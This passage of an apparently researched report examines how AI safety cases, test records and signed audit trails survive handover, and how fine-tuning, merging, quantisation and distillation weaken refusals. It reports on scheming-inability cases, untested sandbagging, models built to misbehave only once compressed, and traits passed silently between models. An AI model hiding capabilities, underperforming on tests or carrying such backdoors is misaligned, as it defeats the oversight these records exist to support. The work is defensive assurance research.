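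*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for these entries. The person filling in the form records the reason for the doubt, the assumptions behind it and how badly it could damage the argument. Anyone who later dismisses the defeater records why, so that reviewers can check the decision. A developer using the form for skipped steps should also record who accepted the omission and when the step is due.

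A developer should explain why it is going ahead despite an open defeater, even though the defeater doesn't show that the system is dangerous. Google listed several defeaters in its safety case and said the case would still hold in the near future. It did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable. A downstream holder would know about the doubts but not how seriously to take them.

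### What a transfer does to the case

Suppose a medical software company licenses Tarn to help hospital laboratories. It would have to recheck each assumption in the original case.

| Assumption in Tarn's case | What the licensee changes | What it has to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model is RC4 | It fine-tunes Tarn on its own documents | Whether the test results still apply |
| The filter checks every answer | It switches off the filter because it blocks legitimate questions | Whether refusals alone are enough |
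| Users have no training | Its users are laboratory staff | Whether Tarn gives serious help to people with skills and equipment |
| Tarn cannot search for information | It connects Tarn to journal articles | Whether Tarn can use the articles to fill gaps in its knowledge |

None of the four assumptions holds any longer, so the licensee can't adopt the main claim. The licensee can still use the safety case to decide which tests to repeat.

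This problem will probably grow as models become more capable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) predicted that early safety cases would mostly rely on a model's inability to cause serious harm. Once models cross dangerous capability thresholds, developers will have to argue that safeguards keep those capabilities from causing unacceptable harm. This inability is a property of the model, so it may survive a transfer, but many safeguards stay with the developer.

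A 12-week trial tested whether a customer could reuse Google's scheming case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, invented a company called RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people. Its chief executive wanted a Gemini 2.5 agent to write product code. Four researchers acted as RobotCorp's experts and decision-makers, and they found three obstacles:

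- Google's claim covered use inside Google and relied on the company's own oversight of its staff and systems. RobotCorp would get the model without that oversight.
- Google was concerned with "severe harm" but did not define it. The earlier reviewers had taken it to mean losses of more than $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million.
- The case still had unresolved defeaters.

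The researchers concluded that Google's inability case was really an argument about control. They limited the proposed use to a coding agent for the product team and designed new safeguards. They also replaced the decision to deploy the agent with one to keep investing in safeguards and evidence.

Their draft case lists 18 defeaters, several of them inherited from Google's case, with a status for each and usually a severity rating. One is that Google's tests of situational awareness had no measures to detect deliberate underperformance. Another is that tools, memory and accumulated context might give the agent abilities that the tested model lacked. A real customer could use such a list to decide which tests to request or run itself. RobotCorp is fictional and nobody gathered evidence for its new safeguards, so the trial shows where reuse fails but not whether the replacement case would succeed.

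### Stated assumptions in the car industry

Carmakers have a similar problem when they buy a chip from a supplier that didn't know which car it would go into. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, deals with this through the "safety element out of context", which ISO (2012) covers in its guidance on the standard.

The supplier starts by making assumptions about the car, such as how quickly the part must respond and which other safety mechanisms will be present. It derives safety requirements from these assumptions and shows that the part meets them. According to Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), it then provides its analyses and a safety manual explaining how to integrate, configure and test the part. The integrator, the company building the part into a larger system, has to confirm that the assumptions are true of the real car. The chipmaker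 Microchip, for example, tells integrators in one manual that they must fulfil all the "Assumptions of Use" it lists. If an assumption doesn't hold for the car, the integrator has to do further work before relying on the supplier's conclusion.

Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to do the same. A developer would state the conditions under which its safety claim holds and what the integrator must do to maintain them. It would also describe known failures and routes of attack, and link its capability results to an exact configuration so that customers could tell when the results no longer applied.

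Tarn's manual might include instructions for integrators not to change the weights, to run the supplied filter on every answer and not to connect the model to outside documents. The instruction not to change the weights would protect customers from a danger the company never tested for, but they wouldn't learn from it that the company had planned a fine-tuning test and dropped it. The manual should therefore give the reason for each instruction, even if the reason is "we did not test this".

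This practice suits AI models less well than it suits chips. A carmaker can measure whether a chip stays within its temperature limits, but a company that deploys a general-purpose model can't predict everything users will ask. Also, someone who downloads open weights may never read the manual.

### Keeping a case up to date

In older industries, people maintain a safety case throughout a system's life, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) identifies this as a characteristic feature of the method. The RobotCorp researchers limited their main claim to three months. If the company moved from Gemini 2.5 to a newer version, the agent would lose its permission to add code to the product until the team revalidated the case.

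Google's scheming case has no clear expiry date. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that this is risky because the case relies on the model lacking certain abilities, and Google is working to improve some of them. One is the model's understanding of its own situation, which makes the model more useful as a product. The reviewers recommend that developers state which observed behaviour would invalidate a case. A downstream holder could then watch for that behaviour after the transfer.

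The standard of safety can change too. Between late April and early July 2026, three new versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, took effect. The company's August risk report lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. Anyone comparing two verdicts needs to know which threshold applied to each.

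### The Nimrod handover

The best-documented failure of a safety case at handover involved the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230, an aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an independent inquiry led by the senior barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe.

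The Nimrod's manufacturer, BAE Systems, had carried out the first two phases of the aircraft's safety case. A project team at the Ministry of Defence, the customer, carried out the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave states in his executive summary that BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The Military Aviation Authority gives the same figure for open hazards and "over 30%" for unclassified ones. The two groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added. H73, the fire hazard involving the hot pipe, was in both.

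At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had completed the task properly and that they could sign it off. Haddon-Cave found that the company "deliberately did not disclose" how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. Many of these hazards had only a vague recommendation for further work. In *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, BAE later acknowledged failings in how it had applied its internal procedures, accepted full responsibility for them and apologised.

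But the customer could have found the open hazards in the written reports BAE had supplied. The project team didn't read them carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon". The project team later classified H73 as "Tolerable".

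A count of open hazards would have missed some of the safety case's errors. The case relied on a fire detection and suppression system in the area where the fire started, but that area had none. It also said the hot pipe was used only during engine start, but crews routinely used it throughout flights. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft could have corrected this, but they had no part in writing the case, and very few of them knew it existed.

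A company receiving an AI model should ask how many defeaters (possible flaws in the safety argument) remain open and read the serious ones before signing anything. It should also check that the safeguards named in the safety case exist in the product it receives.

### Safety cases and risk reports for AI

The UK AI Security Institute has promoted safety cases for advanced AI since 2024. In 2025 its researchers published sketches of safety cases for hypothetical systems, including one based on controlling a model that might be untrustworthy. The sketches show developers what the argument in a safety case could look like.

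Google's safety case about scheming covers a real model, but the outside reviewers couldn't tell whether Google had used it to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

Anthropic publishes risk reports with a similar structure. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims about the danger of misaligned models, some divided into smaller claims, and then lists limitations. For example, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, then acknowledges that they might be better at it than it believes. A customer could treat each limitation as an open defeater. But much of the argument concerns how Anthropic uses and monitors models internally, so a customer couldn't apply it directly to its own business.

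There appears to be no public example of a developer handing over a safety case along with a model. Barrett and colleagues found that leading developers do not supply safety cases that customers could build into their own. Customers have to write their own arguments about control, and the RobotCorp trial suggests that this is difficult even for people with safety engineering experience.

### Confirmation bias

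People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that supports their view. The Nimrod team assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, they looked for documents that would show it was safe instead of looking for gaps. An AI developer has an additional incentive to conclude that its model is safe, because an unfavourable conclusion could delay a launch.

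Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He proposed renaming them "risk cases" so that authors would concentrate on managing danger instead of assuming safety. He also wanted the documents to be short and readable, with operators helping to write them. The new name alone is unlikely to change much, since authors can just as easily assume that they have controlled every risk.

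Outside review addresses the bias more directly. The reviewers of Google's case tried to show that the system was unsafe and built three counter-cases against important parts of the argument. They recommend that reviewers identify possible dangers before reading the developer's list, so that the list doesn't limit their thinking. Their review took about four person-months, and a developer in a hurry may be unwilling to allow that much time.

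Reviewers also need enough access and independence. The evaluation group METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic made no redactions and that the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". They could assess the company's reasoning but had little chance of finding a skipped test that the report didn't mention.

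### Confidence without numbers

Developers also rarely say how confident they are in a way that others can check. Google didn't say how confident it was in its main claim. Anthropic describes its confidence in words. In August, it called severe, unknown and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", supporting this with two smaller claims that it was "unlikely" and two that it was "somewhat unlikely". Several modest reasons can justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they don't share a weakness. Readers can't tell from the words alone how much each reason contributes.

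Numerical ratings would not necessarily be better. The reviewers of Google's case considered calculating how strongly each test supported its claim, but decided the inputs would be too subjective and used categories such as "weak confirmation" and "moderate confirmation" instead. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour. RobotCorp's draft included a target of 1 in 10,000 with no calculation to support it, and the researchers recorded this as a defeater against their own case.

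*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* suggests that developers who can't provide a full assessment of confidence should at least identify the parts of the safety case they consider weakest. For Tarn, the weakest part would probably be the safeguards claim, and a buyer with time for only one new test could use it to check that claim.

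## Signed records and audit trails

A safety case depends on test reports, which a developer could alter after the test or attach to a different model. Hashes, digital signatures and tamper-evident logs let a downstream holder detect such changes. They can also reveal that a required record is missing, but they can't show that a test was sound.

### Hashes, signatures and logs

A recipient who knows the correct hash of a model file or test report can detect even a one-word change. But someone who can replace the report may be able to replace the published hash too, so the recipient also needs to know who vouched for the hash.

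A digital signature shows who signed a file and whether it has changed since. The signer has a private key, which they keep secret, and a matching public key, which anyone can have. Software uses the private key to compute a signature from the file's hash, and anyone with the public key can check it. If a tester signs a report of one week's testing and a manager later changes "one" to "six", the signature no longer matches.

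In an audit trail, the whole sequence of records needs protection. Each entry in a hash-chained log includes the hash of the entry before it. Suppose someone rewrites entry 41, which records the decision to shorten a test. Its hash will no longer match the copy in entry 42. They could update that copy, but this would change entry 42's hash, so they would have to update entry 43 too, and so on to the end of the log.

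A company that holds the only copy of its log can still rewrite every entry. An outsider who had kept a recent hash of the log could detect the change, which is why some systems send their entries to a public "transparency log". These checks can't detect an entry that was false from the start or one that was never made.

### How in-toto checks a series of steps

The recipient needs a list of expected entries to notice that one is missing. The open-source system in-toto combines such a list with signed records. Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues (*in-toto*, 2019) designed it for ordinary software, where attackers had broken into the systems that companies use to write, build and distribute programs. They also wanted it to catch products that had missed a step by mistake.

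The project owner writes and signs a "layout", which names the required steps and lists the public keys of the people or programs allowed to perform each one. Whoever performs a step signs a record with the hashes of the files that went in and came out. The recipient gets the product, the layout and the records, and runs software that makes these checks:

1. The project owner signed the layout, and it hasn't expired.
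2. Every step has enough records signed by people allowed to perform it. The layout can require two or more signers for an important step.
3. The files match from step to step, so nobody swapped one along the way.
4. The product passes any further inspections that the layout tells the recipient's computer to run.

The product fails if any check fails.

### A model with a missing record

Suppose the company behind Tarn uses in-toto for its next model, Tarn 2. Its layout has five steps, including red-teaming, in which people attack the model to find weaknesses.

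| Step | Who must sign | Files in | Files out | Record supplied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Data team | Raw text | Filtered text | Yes |
| Refusal training | Training team | Base model | Tarn 2 | Yes |
| Capability evaluation | Evaluation team | Tarn 2 | Evaluation report | Yes |
| Red-teaming | Outside testing firm | Tarn 2 | Red-team report | No |
| Sign-off | Chief scientist and head of safety | Tarn 2 and both reports | Approval | Yes |

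In simplified form, the layout's entry for red-teaming looks like this:

```json
{
  "_name": "red-teaming",
  "threshold": 1,
  "expected_materials": [
    ["MATCH", "tarn2.weights", "WITH", "PRODUCTS",
     "FROM", "refusal-training"]
  ],
  "expected_products": [["CREATE", "red-team-report.pdf"]],
  "pubkeys": ["key of the outside testing firm"]
}
```

The "MATCH" rule requires the testing firm to attack the same file that came out of refusal training. It would have exposed the mismatch in the original Tarn, where outside testers attacked RC3 but the company released RC4.

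A buyer runs the check on Tarn 2. The layout is valid, and the first three steps have properly signed records. The software finds no record for the red-teaming step, though the layout requires one, so it stops with the error "Link metadata is missing!"

The error doesn't explain why the record is missing. The testing firm may never have started, or it may have finished the work and forgotten to sign. The sign-off record can help the buyer tell which happened, because it lists the hashes of the files the approvers used. If it lists a red-team report, the buyer can ask for the report and check that its hash matches. If it doesn't, the approvers probably signed without one, and the buyer should ask them why.

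### Signed exceptions

The company could have avoided this confusion by supplying a signed exception, which is an omission record with the approver's digital signature. The buyer would then know that the omission was deliberate, and the approver couldn't easily deny the decision later.

The step definition in the 2019 design has no field for an exception, so the check would still fail, and the buyer would need its own policy for what happens next. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a gate that allows, quarantines or blocks a model when it arrives at a company. If the signed evidence is insufficient, the gate quarantines the model and logs what is missing, so that a person can decide what to do. Their position paper doesn't include test results. A buyer could release Tarn 2 from quarantine once its own staff had accepted the exception or repeated the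 red-teaming.

The company could more easily make the check pass by publishing a new layout without the red-teaming step. Project owners are allowed to replace layouts and sometimes have good reasons to. A recipient who sees only the latest version would find nothing wrong, so the developer should log every version and explain each removed step.

### What valid signatures don't show

The project owner decides which steps the layout requires. The in-toto specification (2023) acknowledges that a layout could omit code review and allow a package to be built on an untrusted server. Recipients could see that the layout was insecure, but the software would not block it.

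The five-step layout for Tarn 2 has a gap of this kind. It includes data filtering and refusal training but not pre-training, which comes between them. The data team's record shows that someone produced a filtered dataset, but no record shows that the company trained the base model on it. All five records could be genuine even if the company had trained the model on the unfiltered text.

A genuine record can also describe a poor test. If the outside firm spends an hour on Tarn 2 and signs a one-page report, the red-teaming step passes. The layout could specify the exact program to run for an automated benchmark, but it is harder to specify what counts as a thorough attack by people. A dishonest signer can invent a result. Torres-Arias and colleagues call this a "fake-check" and suggest requiring more than one signer, which helps unless the signers collude.

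"in-toto: Providing farm-to-table guarantees for bits and bytes" compared three real uses of in-toto with 30 past attacks on software makers and found that it would have caught between 83% and 100% of them. Those figures are weak evidence that in-toto would catch skipped safety steps, because the attacks came from people trying to subvert a process that the project owner wanted to protect. An AI developer that wants to launch early may write the layout, which lists the required steps, and could leave those steps out. A buyer would be safer writing its own list and checking the developer's records against it.

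The buyer must also check more than whether the signatures are valid. In *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026) built three automated release gates and tried nine manipulations and faults on each.

| What the gate checks | Problems stopped | Example of a problem it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Every scheduled test passed | 1 of 9 | Nobody had run a mandatory test |
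| Every mandatory test has a signed pass | 3 of 9 | The model team had signed its own robustness result |
| Also who signed, when, and for which files and use | 8 of 9 | The test depended on something missing from its list of inputs |

A team could skip a test and still pass the gate that checked only scheduled tests, by leaving that test off the schedule. The strictest gate took its list of mandatory tests from a separate policy, so the team couldn't shorten the list. But even that gate accepted an outdated fairness result after someone changed the definition of the groups being compared, because nobody had listed that definition as an input to the test.

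### Signing models and their history

The most basic use of signatures in AI is to sign the model itself. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) runs a project that provides tools for this. OpenSSF argues that signing matters because the team that trains a foundation model is generally not the team that deploys it. OpenSSF says the project's contributors include staff at Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

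Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a method in which software lists every file in the model's folder with its hash, and the developer signs the list. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends signing with a certificate that identifies the developer or training system and is valid only long enough to sign one model. The signature goes into a public log, where the company can notice if a rogue employee releases a model in its name.

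A valid signature shows that the files are the ones the developer signed, but not how the developer tested them. The project's *model transparency* page describes adding model card information to the signed statement as an idea for the future. For now, a developer can put the omission record in the model's folder before signing, so that the signature covers it too. If anyone later deletes or edits the record, the signature will no longer be valid.

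A signature on a model doesn't carry over to modified versions. Many people run compressed versions made by someone other than the developer, and Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that signing the original doesn't show which compressed file to trust. A recipient could in principle repeat the compression and compare hashes, but none of the 198 popular repositories they examined recorded the software environment needed to do this reliably.

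Other systems record how the developer made the files. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework whose records identify the system that built a piece of software, the build settings and the components used. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against treating such a record as automatic proof that the software is safe, that it meets its requirements or that a person with authority approved it.

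TAIBOM (Trusted AI Bill of Materials) adds signatures to the kind of information found in an AI bill of materials. *TAIBOM*, by Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, proposes signing the datasets, training code, settings and weights separately, then linking them. For Tarn 2, these links would fill the gap around pre-training, because the record for the weights would identify the dataset used to train them.

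Safronov and colleagues' system assumes that dataset providers and signers are honest, so they caution that "trusted" does not mean "secure." They have not yet worked out how to withdraw signatures when someone discovers that a dataset was compromised. Because very large datasets are hard to sign, the researchers suggest signing samples instead, which would save time but could miss changes outside the sample.

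People can still sign false statements about which dataset they used. Atlas, a system from Intel Labs, reduces this risk by collecting records automatically during training. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), who developed it, were partly concerned that outside contractors might "shorten or omit critical steps to reduce their cost". Their software runs alongside the training program and hashes its input and output files. It then signs a record that includes the hash of the previous stage's record, and sends the new record to a log. A recipient can trace the chain backwards and notice a missing stage if they know which stages to expect.

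### Tests in secure hardware

Atlas runs the training program in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the machine's operator can't read or alter. The hardware can also sign a statement identifying the software it loaded. This makes it possible to prove which test someone ran on which weights.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for running safety benchmarks. The developer loads an encrypted model into the protected environment, and the auditor loads the encrypted test program and questions. The developer never sees the questions, so it can't train the model to answer them, and the auditor never sees the weights. After the test, the hardware signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the program and the questions. The statement then goes into a public log.

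The design can also run the model for customers in protected hardware and confirm with each answer that it came from the tested model. This would solve one of the problems Audrey Tang raised, that outsiders can't tell whether a published test was run on the model they are using. The design doesn't show which other tests the developer ran or skipped, and it suits automated benchmarks better than weeks of red-teaming by people. Everyone involved also has to trust the hardware maker, and researchers have found ways to attack such hardware.

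The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on ordinary processors, because the secure environment didn't support graphics processors (GPUs), the chips normally used for AI. Running the model in the secure environment cost 2.2 times as much as running it on similar processors outside it, which in turn cost 21.7 times as much as using a GPU. The secure test therefore cost about 48 times as much as a normal one, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) compared with $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues expected that suitable GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times.

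The slowdown appears to be much smaller on newer hardware. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared the same machine with its security features on and off. Models ran about 1–3% slower with them on, although poor software settings could raise the slowdown to 30–40%. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures, and they didn't measure the time needed to start the secure environment or verify its signed statement. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports similar results, with a slowdown of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion.

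| Task | Measured overhead | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Verify a software package with in-toto | Less than 0.6 seconds | Torres-Arias and colleagues |
| Check one signed test record | About 42 millionths of a second | Mukhopadhyay and Nalla |
| Record the fine-tuning of small models | Less than 8% of training time | Spoczynski and colleagues |
| Run a model on secure GPUs | About 1–3% | Asad and Grunseid |
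| Train a model on eight secure GPUs | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |

Safronov and colleagues give no figures for TAIBOM. The other papers suggest that the extra computation is a weak excuse for not signing test records. Whether to secure a full training run is a harder decision, since 10% of a large training budget could pay for a lot of safety testing.

### What a new internal team needs

When a model moves between teams in the same company, the new team can usually trust that the files are genuine. Its main problem is finding out what the old team decided and why. Three kinds of record would help, shown here with the original Tarn:

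| Record | What each entry contains | What Tarn's new team could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Decision log | The date, the decision, who took part, the evidence they had and the options they rejected | Why outside testing fell from six weeks to one |
| Approval record | The approver's name and role, the hash of the approved model and any conditions | Whether anyone responsible for safety agreed to the cut |
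| Exception register | Every unresolved omission record, with an owner and a due date | That five weeks of testing are due by 31 July |

The decision log is the hardest record to reconstruct. A test report shows what the testers found, but usually not which results they distrusted or which dangers they wanted to examine next. If the testers leave before the handover, the new team may repeat work the testers had found useless, or rely on a score the testers knew was wrong.

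Some technical details disappear even if everyone stays on the team. Grác and Ukrop note in *Unpacking AI's black box* that information such as the hardware and software versions used is often available only while the model is being trained. The team has to save it then rather than wait for a handover meeting months later.

Each entry in the exception register needs a named owner, and the handover should transfer every entry to someone on the new team. Due dates are useful because people forget temporary arrangements. Monthly reviews would give a company several chances to notice a gap like Anthropic's 11 months without bioweapon classifiers on contractor chats, if someone had entered it in the register.

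Staff departures can also cause problems with signatures. In in-toto, a project owner cancels someone's key by publishing a new layout without it, and records signed with that key then stop counting. This is sensible when an employee was dishonest, but if a company removes the keys of everyone who resigns, verification will fail for steps those people carried out properly. Layouts also expire, so someone has to renew them for models still in use. The new team therefore needs to know who holds the project owner's key. The company should guard that key closely, because whoever has it can rewrite the list of required steps.

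### Evidence from public projects

Little is publicly known about how leading AI companies keep internal records, but public machine-learning projects offer some indirect evidence. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla studied 714 projects that use Data Version Control, a tool that saves time by rerunning a stage of work only when one of its listed inputs changes. If the list is incomplete, the tool can keep an outdated result.

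The researchers replayed 38,083 saved changes to these projects. In 3.3% of them, the tool would have reused at least one result after an unlisted piece of code or setting had changed, and 31% of the projects were affected at least once. Most of these changes were probably harmless. The researchers examined 40 cases by hand and judged that 14 could plausibly have altered the result. Evaluation stages were affected more often than data preparation or training, which is worrying because people use evaluation results to decide whether to release a model.

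One of the projects estimates house values for property tax in Cook County, Illinois. In January 2024, its maintainers changed one line in the program that checks how fair the estimates are. They hadn't listed that program as an input, so the tool would have kept the old results. They added the missing programs to the list in August 2024, and the researchers found no outdated results in the 141 changes that followed.

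The researchers also tried to rerun 40 affected stages using only what each project had published. Only three ran successfully and gave consistent results when repeated on the same version. Others failed because of missing files, missing software or errors in the code. The attempts had a three-minute limit and no internet access, and public projects may be less carefully maintained than a company's own. Even so, having the code doesn't guarantee that a new team can repeat an old test. The team could rerun one important evaluation before the handover ends, while the people who know about any missing pieces can still help.

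## What happens to the record when a model is modified

A signed test report applies to one exact file, so anyone who changes the weights produces a model with no report of its own. The old results may still be useful, because the new model resembles the old one in many ways. But someone has to work out which results still hold, and people often modify a model several times before a company builds a product on it.

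Tarn could easily go through four such changes. A small software company fine-tunes it to answer questions about employment law in English and Korean. A hobbyist merges the result with a version of Tarn that writes code. A third person compresses the merged model to run on a laptop. A start-up then trains a new, smaller model on the compressed model's answers. The start-up's customers are now four steps away from the omission record, where they would have learned about the fine-tuning test that Tarn's developer dropped.

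### Fine-tuning

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, in tests on Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a larger scale in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned eight chat models on only harmless data to make 138 versions, and measured the share of harmful requests each version complied with. That share rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 versions. The original Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.7% of the requests, while its versions with weakened refusals complied with between 34% and 84%.

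The type of data made a large difference. In the main experiment, which covered seven of the models, general instructions and coding tasks weakened refusals in 54 of 63 versions. Maths problems and medical exam questions did so in only three of 42, all versions of the same model.

The law firm's supplier still can't skip testing on the basis of this pattern. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on the same set of maths problems substantially weakened refusals in Llama 3.1 8B, whereas Cao and colleagues saw almost no change in it. Different training settings may explain the disagreement. Cao and colleagues also found that repeating the same training with a different random seed sometimes changed compliance by as much as 26 points. A company that retrains its model on identical data therefore needs to test it again.

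To investigate why the refusals weakened, Cao and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones using each original model's internal activity, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the classifiers still separated the two almost perfectly in all 138 versions. Just before the answer began, the classifiers missed a median of 39% of the harmful requests in versions with weakened refusals. The fine-tuned models still contained the information that a request was harmful but acted on it less often. Evidence that a model can recognise harmful requests therefore can't replace a test of how it responds to them.

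The effect can also vary by language. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned a small multilingual model on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. They sent it 291 harmful requests in each language and used a second AI model to flag unsafe answers. The share of flagged answers rose from 5.2% to 17.9% in Korean, with no detectable change in English. The Korean share rose about as much when they left Korean out of the training data.

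Part of that rise came from the grader. Three native Korean speakers, who didn't know which answers came from the fine-tuned model, each found an increase, but only about 40% to 75% as large as the grader's. The grader also flagged more of the model's answers to harmless questions than before. The supplier should test in both languages and have a Korean speaker read a sample of the answers.

For the employment-law version of Tarn, the supplier can still rely on facts about how the developer trained the original. The supplier has to repeat the refusal test, and it has to repeat the biology test because weaker refusals could reveal knowledge that the original's refusals had hidden. The effect of any data filtering would probably survive the modification, as it did in experiments by O'Brien and colleagues.

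### Merging

People merge models by combining the weights of two or more versions with the same structure, often by some form of averaging. Merging takes little computing power and no new training data, so a hobbyist can do it without running a safety test.

The main danger in merging models is that one parent may have had weaker safeguards than the other. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024), Hammoud and colleagues found that popular merging methods passed on the parent models' misalignment along with their skills. The merged Tarn therefore needs the records of both its parents. Unless both parents' training data was filtered, its maker can't say that the merged model's was. Neither parent's refusal results apply to the merged model, because merging changed both sets of weights.

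### Quantisation

Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely. A 4-bit copy allows only 16 values per weight and takes up about a quarter of the space. Whoever makes the copy usually checks that it still gives good answers, and may assume it is still safe.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested that assumption on 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In nine combinations, the quality score stayed within two points of the original or improved, but the refusal rate on harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. A tenth combination narrowly missed the quality limit. In the worst case, a copy of Llama 3.2 1B scored 8 points higher on quality than the original, so someone who checked only quality would have preferred it, but its refusal rate was 68 points lower.

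The format mattered more than the degree of compression. Two popular 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, produced seven of the nine cases. In another widely used 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, refusal rates never changed by more than 3 percentage points.

Compression can also make a model refuse more. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small models with their 4-bit copies, having registered the main tests in advance:

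| Model | Test | Harmful or requested content, original | Same measure, 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Continuing an answer that had already begun to comply | 18.0% | 24.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Responding to prompts designed to get past refusals | 45.0% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | Both | No significant change | No significant change |

The Llama copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it was not simply better at spotting danger. Kaya then randomly changed the weights by the same amount as the compression had. These random changes had little effect on average, so the shifts depended on the particular rounding errors in each copy and were not predictable from the size of the file.

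The two studies got different results for Llama 3.2 3B. Kadadekar found that the refusal rate for harmful requests was over 20 points lower in AWQ and GPTQ copies, while Kaya found that a standard 4-bit copy became more cautious. The studies used different tools and prompts, so both results may be right. A holder can infer little from either result about a copy that someone else made.

Automatic grading is a problem here too. The AI grader in Kaya's study missed many harmful answers. With hand labeling, the increase for Qwen2.5 3B was about 19 points instead of 6, though with wide uncertainty. Nikkumbh and colleagues' grader had counted too many answers as harmful.

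Deliberate tampering is also a risk. Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 that someone can build a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once compressed. Even thorough testing of the original would not reveal this. Good compression preserves most of a model's abilities, so the person who compresses Tarn can probably keep the results on what it knows, but has to repeat the tests of what it refuses.

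### Distillation and hidden heritage

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on answers from another, the teacher. The start-up's student receives none of Tarn's weights. Filtering hazardous biology out of Tarn's training data doesn't help the student if its own pre-training data contained that material. The student will learn to refuse only if the answers it was trained on included refusals, or if someone teaches it separately.

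A student model trained on a teacher model's outputs may take on the teacher's habits. Developers shape many open-weight models with synthetic data, imitated preferences or feedback from other models, and rarely disclose this in a standard way. Chae and colleagues call this gap in documentation a "hidden heritage problem". A downstream holder can't tell whether a model's refusals came from its developer's own safety work or from copying another company's model. If they were copied, the developer may have no tests or training data of its own to explain them.

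A developer can't always remove unwanted traits by reading through the generated data. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites 2025 research by Cloud and colleagues on traits that pass between models through seemingly unrelated examples. In the best-known experiment, a teacher model with a preference for owls wrote lists of numbers. A student model trained on the numbers named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%, though the lists never mentioned animals. The researchers got similar results with a teacher that behaved harmfully, even after they filtered its output.

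The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. This limits the danger, but it also makes lineage important for safety. A company that trains one version of Tarn on data from another has more reason to worry than a company that uses Tarn's answers to train an unrelated model. A company can only tell which case applies if it knows where both models came from.

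### How Hugging Face records a model's parents

On Hugging Face, publishers can name a model's parent in the "base_model" field at the top of the model card. They can list several parents for a merge, and the site distinguishes fine-tuned, merged and quantised versions, as well as adapters, which are small add-on files of extra weights. It uses these entries to draw a model tree that links each model to its parents and children. For the merged Tarn, the field would look like this:

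```yaml
base_model:
  - example/tarn-employment-law
  - example/tarn-code
base_model_relation: merge
```

Publishers fill in the field voluntarily, so a model with no declared parent may be original or may have a parent its publisher didn't declare. The field also has no place for a teacher model whose answers the developer used, so the start-up's model could appear to have no connection to Tarn.

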